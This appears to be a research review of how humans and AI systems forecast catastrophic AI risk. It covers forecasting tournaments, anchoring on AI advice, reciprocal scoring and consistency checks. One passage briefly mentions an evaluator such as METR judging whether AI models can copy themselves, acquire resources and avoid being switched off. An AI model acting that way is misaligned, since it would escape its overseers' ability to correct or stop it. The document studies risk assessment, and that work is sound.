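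These groups are tiny, and Ming did not assign people to them. The nine successful people also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any method. People who mostly adopted the AI's answer still had nearly twice the models' average error, which suggests that they didn't simply copy it. Ming presents the results as preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

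### Thirty crowdfunded ventures

Averaging can also make a good machine forecast worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), examined forecasts for 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. People and language models read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers registered the predictions before they knew the results.

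The human forecasters were 346 managers, who compared projects in pairs, and three investors with business-school training, who each ranked all 30. The study measured accuracy by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect and random guessing averages 0. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst scored 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Averaging the model's ranking with the best investor's lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.67.

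The weaker source didn't have to lower the result. For an equal mix of two rankings, the correlation with the outcome is roughly

(r₁ + r₂)/√(2 + 2r₁₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rankings' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Csaszar and colleagues report correlations between the investors and the top models of roughly 0.2 to 0.58. Putting 0.58 into the formula gives 0.67, the result they found. If the best investor had been just as accurate but had correlated with the model at only 0.2, the mix would have scored about 0.77 and beaten the model.

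The comparison also favours the single model, because the researchers identified the best one after the results were known. Someone choosing in advance could easily pick a worse model, and a human partner might be more useful to that one. The fall from 0.74 to 0.67 is also small for a sample of 30 projects, where even the much larger gap between the best model and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063.

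Overall accuracy may not be the right measure when a few cases matter most. The managers' ranking was poor overall, but the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects. The best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. People assessing catastrophic risk also care most about a few extreme cases, so an expert whose judgement lowers average accuracy could still be worth consulting about those cases.

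Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human with the final say makes a better machine's answer worse. This could well happen, but they didn't test it, because they averaged separate rankings and none of the people saw the AI's predictions.

### When an expert reviews a machine's estimate

An expert who reviews a machine-written risk estimate does see the machine's answer. Her judgement may then stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Researchers often measure how far advice moves people as

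weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

An expert who starts at 2%, sees an AI estimate of 0.2% and settles on 1.1% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5.

People often seem to move about halfway from their own estimate towards an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. On average they moved 51% of the way, and they moved towards the AI's answer whether it was better or worse than their own. Time pressure seemed to make the effect stronger. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) tested business forecasts and found that people moved 55% to 65% of the way towards AI advice and 55% towards a human expert's, with wide margins of error. People may therefore treat AI advice much like any other advice.

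An expert who moves halfway towards the machine's forecast is taking an equal average of the two, so the move helps or hurts under the same conditions as averaging. It causes a further problem if an analyst doesn't know about it. Suppose the analyst averages the expert's revised 1.1% with the machine's 0.2% to get 0.65%. The machine's figure then has three quarters of the weight, though the analyst thinks it has half.

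A panel can lose its independence in the same way. If four experts privately believe 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%, and all move halfway towards the AI's estimate of 0.2%, their estimates become 0.35%, 0.6%, 1.1% and 2.1%. The range has halved, so they appear to agree more, although they have learned nothing except the AI's estimate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that careless use of AI advice can undermine the benefits of human diversity.

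The simplest protection is for the expert to record her estimate, with a range and reasons, before she opens the machine's report. This won't stop her from moving towards the machine's figure afterwards, as the pathologists did even though they had given their own estimates first. But it preserves her independent judgement, so the analyst can choose how to weight it and later score her first estimate, the machine's estimate and her revised one separately. Keeping the first estimate on record also limits the damage from a bad revision, which matters because Ming's worst results came from people who, like this expert, used AI to check a prior guess.

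Checking an AI's estimates for implausible values, as SaferAI's single reviewer did, is much quicker. It can catch a very large error, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three may look reasonable, especially to someone who has just read the argument for it.

Recording independent estimates for every factor in a long risk model would take a lot of expert time. Berger and colleagues' method for yes/no decisions could save some of it. A person and an AI system decide separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. In tests on six existing datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting, the method needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote of three people and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

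An expert could estimate a random sample of a risk model's factors without seeing the AI's estimates. Where the two differ by more than, say, a factor of three, a second expert could estimate the same factor without seeing either figure. If large differences were common in the sample, the analyst would have good reason to get independent estimates for the remaining factors.

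## Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run risk estimates to trust?

A company whose model forecasts elections and interest rates well could argue that regulators should also trust the model's estimates of catastrophic risk. Superforecasters could make the same argument about their own estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has some of the best evidence on whether this argument is sound, because it asked the same people about the next few years and about the rest of the century.

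### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to learn how likely forecasters and experts thought various global disasters were, and whether either group could persuade the other. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps these two figures, but its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on long-run risks in general.

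The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. In the later stages, superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. Each team also wrote up the main arguments on both sides. There were 59 questions, or 172 by the institute's later count, which probably treats each date and part as a separate question.

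The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on longer-range questions it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk from AI.

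| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

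The disagreement between superforecasters and experts about extinction risk is not mainly about whether advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the world about as much, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

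### Why neither side persuaded the other

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had a financial reason to share their best arguments. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of them still didn't want to change their forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

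The format may be part of the reason. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. He didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, and he found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

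The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. People who join a months-long tournament about human extinction probably find it more plausible than their colleagues do.

A smaller follow-up project by the Forecasting Research Institute removed some of these problems. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged.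 More time and attention therefore probably would not have produced agreement in the larger tournament.

The 22 participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most narrow their disagreement. They started about 25 percentage points apart and expected the best question to close the gap by about one point. Another question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a conclusion would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected their estimate to barely change by 2030.

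The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their dispute is therefore about when the danger comes, and a record of short-run accuracy could help settle it only if that record is relevant to the timing.

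### The first 38 answers

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

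This result doesn't support either group's claim to be the better judge. Neither the accuracy that earned the superforecasters their title nor the specialists' knowledge gave an overall advantage.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

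The clearest errors were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
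| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though the results still surprised them. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten had already pointed out a similar error about training costs. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, but a leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

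Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

Specialists in both fields thus expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed. Or specialists may generally expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field that progressed quickly. Four results on AI can't show which explanation is right.

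### Does a good record carry over to 2100?

Suppose one forecaster has scored better than another on resolved questions. To conclude that her risk estimate for 2100 deserves more trust, we need to assume that her lead came from skill and that the same skill helps predict disasters decades away.

There is a decent case for both assumptions. In the Good Judgment Project, accuracy persisted from year to year and carried over between topics. Habits such as starting from past frequencies and revising by the right amount should help with almost any question. Superforecasters also seem to be much better than the public at giving probabilities near zero. Since nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, the alternative to indirect evidence may be to trust whoever has the best credentials or sounds the most confident.

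A bad record can also be informative, particularly if it undermines the reasons for a forecast. Some teams in the tournament argued that AI risk was low because scaling laws might fail, meaning models might stop improving predictably as developers used more computing power and data. Anyone who relied on that argument should have become more worried after the benchmark results, while someone who expected AI to advance quickly but thought it could never kill everyone had no such reason to change their mind.

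The institute checked part of the inference directly by testing whether participants who were more accurate in the short run held different views about long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't rule out a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck on 38 questions would also weaken any correlation measured. For example, if lasting differences in skill accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.13, which is below that threshold. A much longer record might show that skilled forecasters tend to give higher or lower risk estimates than others.

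Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates would only show what accurate forecasters believe. They could share a mistake about 2100, just as both groups in the tournament shared a mistake about AI benchmarks.

### Few questions, and related ones

The four AI results show how easily a short record can mislead. As a rough calculation, we can treat each result as a yes/no event and start with even odds on whether the superforecasters or the experts had the better picture of AI progress. The experts gave the actual results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts.

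But the results weren't independent, because better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and made the Olympiad result possible. If the four questions in effect tested the same thing, the fair odds are closer to the average ratio, about 2.8 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between that and the odds for four independent results, so the evidence could be anything from strong to slight.

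Waiting for the long-run questions to resolve wouldn't help much. If AI hasn't caused human extinction by 2100, the odds that the superforecasters were right rather than the experts would rise by less than 3%, because the superforecasters put the chance of avoiding it at 99.62% and the experts put it at 97%.

### Different causes

Benchmark scores depend mostly on what AI developers do, such as how much computing power they buy and which training methods work. A catastrophe also depends on attackers' choices or a model's misalignment, and on how governments and defenders respond. A forecaster could easily be good at predicting benchmark scores and bad at predicting catastrophes.

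When the institute compared the tournament participants who were most and least concerned about AI, it found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators, even though the two groups disagreed most about extinction from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If two people give nearly the same answers to every question that resolves soon, we can't use their scores on those questions to judge which of them is right about 2100.

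Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest the explanation that people look for evidence to confirm their views once there is little risk that an outcome will embarrass them. That could explain why the most worried participants also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run. However, it is consistent to expect ordinary progress until 2030 and disaster in 2060, so extreme long-range forecasts aren't wrong just because they come without extreme short-range ones.

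The organisers knew about this difficulty before they began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Estimating very small probabilities may also require a different skill from the one most short-run questions test. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages reportedly lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

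### Base rates that may not last

Forecasters who assume that the future will resemble the past score well for as long as it does. The success of the two simple algorithms makes this a serious concern. People worry about advanced AI because it might break with past trends.

The superforecasters' estimates imply such a break. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, or roughly 0.001% a year. Between 2030 and 2050 their medians imply about 0.036% a year, nearly thirty times as much. By their estimates, only about 1/200 of the risk up to 2100 falls before 2030. The institute can therefore score them only on a period in which they expect almost no risk.

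The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will at least show whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, while experts gave it 9%. A yes would be strong evidence that the experts had better expectations about AI progress, but it wouldn't show what such a system would do to us.

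### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks for new forecasts every month over three years. It surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute gives the panel's size as over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, though not everyone answers every survey. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry experts, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank researchers.

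Repeated surveys show how quickly people change their minds, which a single tournament can't do well. They also regularly produce questions that resolve within a year or two. But some of the LEAP panel's questions depend on its own future opinion. For example, the question on artificial general intelligence is whether more than half the panellists will agree by 2100 that it exists. Such questions are easy to misread. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its account of a similar question after outside readers objected.

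A question from spring 2026 has a more objective answer. The panel forecast the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

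| | Longest task at 80% reliability |
|---|---|
| Record on 20 April | 1.5 hours |
| Public's median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3 hours |
| Experts' median forecast | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 3.5 hours |
| METR's measurement on 8 May | 3.1 hours |

The 8 May measurement of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model came three days before the survey closed. It had already passed the public's forecast and covered more than four fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of a year-end record of 3.4 or 3.5 hours could still prove right, but only if the record grew by just 10% to 13% in the remaining seven months or so.

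The experts' median implied that the record would double about every seven months. Growing at that pace from the May measurement, the record would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice their forecast. Progress could have slowed after such a jump, because one unusually good model may only bring forward an improvement that was due later. A single benchmark is also weak evidence about AI progress in general.

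People close to the measurements have also been surprised. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a researcher who now works at METR wrote that software engineering forecasts made only a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

The superforecasters now expect AI progress on this measure at least as soon as the experts do. Their median date for 80% reliability on eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the first tournament, in 2022, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. A regulator who relied on that result would have been out of date by 2026.

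### Using experts as the standard for AI estimates

Human experts' forecasting errors affect how simulated experts are evaluated, because researchers have mostly judged the simulations' risk estimates by how closely they match human ones. In 2022, human experts gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance. Judged by closeness to that figure, an AI system that gave 9% would have been rated above one that gave 40%, even though the first would have repeated the experts' mistake.

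Experts underestimated AI progress on the tournament's benchmarks, at the Olympiad and on the virology test in the study of biological risk. These errors share some causes, so they are weaker evidence than independent errors would be. But they are enough to reject the assumption that an AI-generated estimate must be wrong if it predicts faster progress than experts do.

Raising every expert estimate of risk in response would be a mistake. The experts mostly expected AI to reach a given level of ability later than it did. A risk model like SaferAI's estimates how much harm would follow if a system had that ability, and an error about timing doesn't imply an error in that estimate. The laboratory trial with novices tested a question closer to this one, and raising the experts' forecasts there would have made them less accurate.

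An assessor can reduce the timing problem by measuring what current systems can do instead of relying on forecasts of it. She still needs forecasts to decide how long an assessment will stay valid and to estimate when a model will reach the next risk tier, as called for in the EU's Code of Practice. Experts have tended to put such dates too late, so if a developer relied on their median forecast, its new model could reach the next tier before the next planned assessment.

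## Can a risk estimate be checked before any outcome arrives?

A good record on short-run questions doesn't show whether estimates of catastrophic risk are accurate, and sceptics argue that only the catastrophe itself could. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody has such records for catastrophic AI risk. The events haven't happened, the near misses are poorly documented, and the models exist to help people avoid the outcomes that would validate them.

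Even the outcome might be only weak evidence of which estimate was better. One year without a disaster barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, and a successful warning prevents the event that would have supported it. Suppose one risk model puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 10%, the government responds with safeguards that reduce it to 1%, and no disaster occurs. A rival model that put the chance at 1% from the start would appear at least as accurate.

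Risk estimates can also miss scenarios. SaferAI modelled nine kinds of cyberattack out of a far larger number, and even perfect estimates for those nine would not cover a disaster caused by another kind. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, whereas a regulator checking whether risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

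The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities for rare or unique events unless the system involved is purely physical. They call other such estimates "pseudo-quantification". Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws, but there are no such laws for what attackers or governments will do.

No method available today can show that a 1% estimate of catastrophe is correct, but some decisions don't depend on the total risk. Suppose one risk model estimates that three safeguards would prevent $10 million, $6 million and $2 million of damage a year, and another estimates $100 million, $50 million and $10 million for the same safeguards. The amounts differ widely, but both models rank the same safeguard first. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute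 accuracy. However, it doesn't help a regulator decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and two models can produce the same ranking because they share a mistake.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to be skilled and honest, her best guess at their answer should also be her best guess at the truth.

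*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They would win if they all said zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and expect to reach her answer by doing the same, only that answer will win.

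The incentive to be honest weakens when a forecaster thinks the other group is wrong. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, she cares both about the truth and about the prize, and loses utility with the square of her distance from each. Her best report is then

report = (α × her own estimate + π × the median she expects)/(α + π)

where α is the weight she gives to the truth and π is the weight of the prize. If she believes a risk is 5%, expects the other group to say 1%, and gives both equal weight, she should report 3%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 1%. The model avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so that she expects the others to agree with her. Superforecasters and AI experts who had argued for months without agreeing could hardly assume that.

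Forecasters also have less reason to use rare knowledge. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few people know, and each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. Karger and colleagues calculate that a team of 50 would miss it only 0.5% of the time, so she should use it. But a team of ten would miss it about 35% of the time. Panels on AI risk are often that small, and they include specialists because specialists know things that others don't.

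### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win prizes only through a random draw.

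The table shows the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's mean. More negative numbers mean better forecasts.

| Group | Error of the best guess | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two groups with an accuracy incentive were statistically indistinguishable on their best guesses, and both beat the control group. On the full range of estimates, which included unlikely high and low values, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the other incentive group. This difference is minor for most questions, but it matters for catastrophic risk, where the unlikely values are the important ones.

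The experiment was also easier than the intended use, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. Participants were therefore predicting the forecasts of people who had a reason to be right. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes the set-up as closer to "proxy scoring", in which a good estimate stands in for the answer, than to reciprocal scoring. For a question about 2100, no outcome would be available for scoring either group.

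Karger and colleagues' second study came closer to this situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted how many Americans would die from COVID-19, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Most of these outcomes could never be observed, so forecasters were paid according to how close they came to the other team's median. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020.

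Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The two independent teams had excellent records and agreed closely on the relative merits of the policies, yet their joint forecast for 2021 was wrong by almost a factor of three.

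Later research gave the rankings mixed support. Other studies also found that contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people had relatively little effect. But they found weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that their version of the order was stricter than most that American states adopted.

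Participants mostly seem to have reported their beliefs honestly. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed using reciprocal scoring for judgements of existential risk. The method scores forecasters on how well they predict another panel's median, so it can give them a reason to work on a question that will never be resolved. But the score measures agreement, and language models could agree for bad reasons. If a developer ran two panels of copies of the same model, each could predict the other's median almost perfectly without communicating with it or knowing anything about the risk.

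### Do the probabilities fit together?

A consistency check looks for estimates that can't all be right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

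A trader could profit from this mistake without knowing anything about the election. He pays 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins by at least 1%, and sells a ticket that pays $1 if she wins by at least 5% for 50 cents, which leaves him with 10 cents. If she wins by 5% or more, the two payouts cancel out and he keeps the 10 cents. If she loses or wins by less than 1%, neither ticket pays and he still keeps it. If she wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, he makes $1.10.

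Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They apply ten checks, including whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, and whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both.

They tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared each model's consistency with its Brier score on resolved questions. On questions from forecasting platforms, inconsistency on the conditional check just described correlated with the Brier score at 0.92, so models that failed the check more tended to forecast worse. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. For platform and news questions respectively, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 for the check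 on opposites, and 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined.

Consistency therefore predicts accuracy to some extent, but how well it does so depends heavily on the check used. Part of the relationship comes from better models being better in general. Errors on MMLU, a general exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those of the combined checks. Paleka and colleagues also excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, to avoid overstating their result.

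A forecaster who knows nothing can still pass several consistency checks. Someone who answers 50% to every question gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, and gives the same answer however a question is worded. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a small model by adjusting its answers to make them more consistent with one another. The model became more consistent on the checks they had used, but its consistency on other checks and the accuracy of its forecasts didn't reliably improve.

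In the election example, a simple repair moves both probabilities to the midpoint, 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the repair makes it worse. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a language model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before revising those forecasts. They compared it with other methods on past ForecastBench questions, using forecasts by GPT-5.1 as the starting point.

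| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the "at least" kind |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The bottom row is the most useful for a regulator because that method removed every violation but made the forecasts worse. A developer who advertised a perfectly consistent set of AI-generated risk estimates would tell us very little about their accuracy.

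Standard consistency thresholds are also too loose for small risks. If p is the probability a model gives to an event and q is the probability it gives to the event not happening, Paleka and colleagues calculate the violation as

violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

In these checks, a violation of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. A model scores about 0.01 if it gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. Suppose a model gives a 0.3% chance that an epidemic will happen and a 98.5% chance that it won't. The second answer implies a risk of 1.5%, five times the first, but the violation is only about 0.005, so the model passes. An assessor who uses these checks on catastrophic risks should also check the ratio between the implied risks.

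Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from questions that resolve in 2028. Researchers can then test whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead. Until then, the checks can prove that at least one estimate is wrong, but passing them is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

### Which inputs matter?

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs of a risk model to see how much the result changes. Suppose an analyst expects 1,000 attacks a year, a 3% success rate and $1 million of damage per successful attack, but is unsure about all three numbers. Her estimates give an expected damage of $30 million a year.

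| Input | Plausible range | Resulting total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 800 to 1,250 | $24 million to $37.5 million |
| Chance of success | 1% to 9% | $10 million to $90 million |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million to $2 million | $15 million to $60 million |

She should spend her research budget on estimating the chance of success. Better data on the number of attacks would hardly help, and a reviewer needn't worry much if the estimate of that number is a little off.

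Changing one input at a time can hide how uncertain the total is. The damage is $4 million with all three inputs at the low end and $225 million with all three at the high end. These extremes would matter less if the inputs varied independently, but Jackson and colleagues think AI capabilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Most risk models leave out such links, partly because there are so many, with ten possible pairs among five inputs and 45 among ten.

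When inputs interact, an analyst can use Shapley values to divide a change in the result between them. She changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks from 100 to 200 and raises their success rate from 1% to 4%, and each successful attack causes $1 million of damage. Damage rises from $1 million to $8 million. If the number of attacks changes first, the extra attacks add $1 million and the higher success rate adds $6 million. In the other order, the success rate adds $3 million and the extra attacks add $4 million. On average, the success rate accounts for $4.5 million of the increase and the number of attacks for $2.5 million.

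The workshop proposed repeating this calculation with estimates from different panels. If the most important input stays the same, the conclusion about where to look is fairly robust. This would be a good test for simulated experts. SaferAI's human and simulated panels agreed on the probabilities but differed widely on quantities such as the number of attackers, so they could easily give different answers about what drives the risk.

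Sensitivity analysis doesn't compare the model with the world. If the true success rate is 20%, outside the analyst's range, the table won't show that, or that the model is missing a factor. The analysis is most useful for choosing which part of the model to test.

### Testing one step in a trial

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the estimate for one step of a risk model, such as a novice's chance of completing a hacking task with AI help, against the result of a randomised trial. They call this partial validation, describe it as underexplored, and report no results of their own.

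The laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about is close to what the workshop participants have in mind. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the core tasks, so a risk model based on their numbers would have had a large error at this step, and the trial would have exposed it without any catastrophe. But the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the AI models, because so few people in either group finished.

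The number of participants a trial needs limits which steps researchers can test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, they need roughly 200 people in each group. For a rise from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300. The rate doubles in both cases, but the second trial is probably unaffordable if each participant spends weeks in a laboratory.

The estimate also has to be made before the result is known. An analyst who has seen the result can adjust the risk model to match it, and a language model may have read about it in training. The fairest procedure is for people and AI systems to submit estimates for a trial whose results aren't out yet, which amounts to a small forecasting tournament on one step of the risk model.

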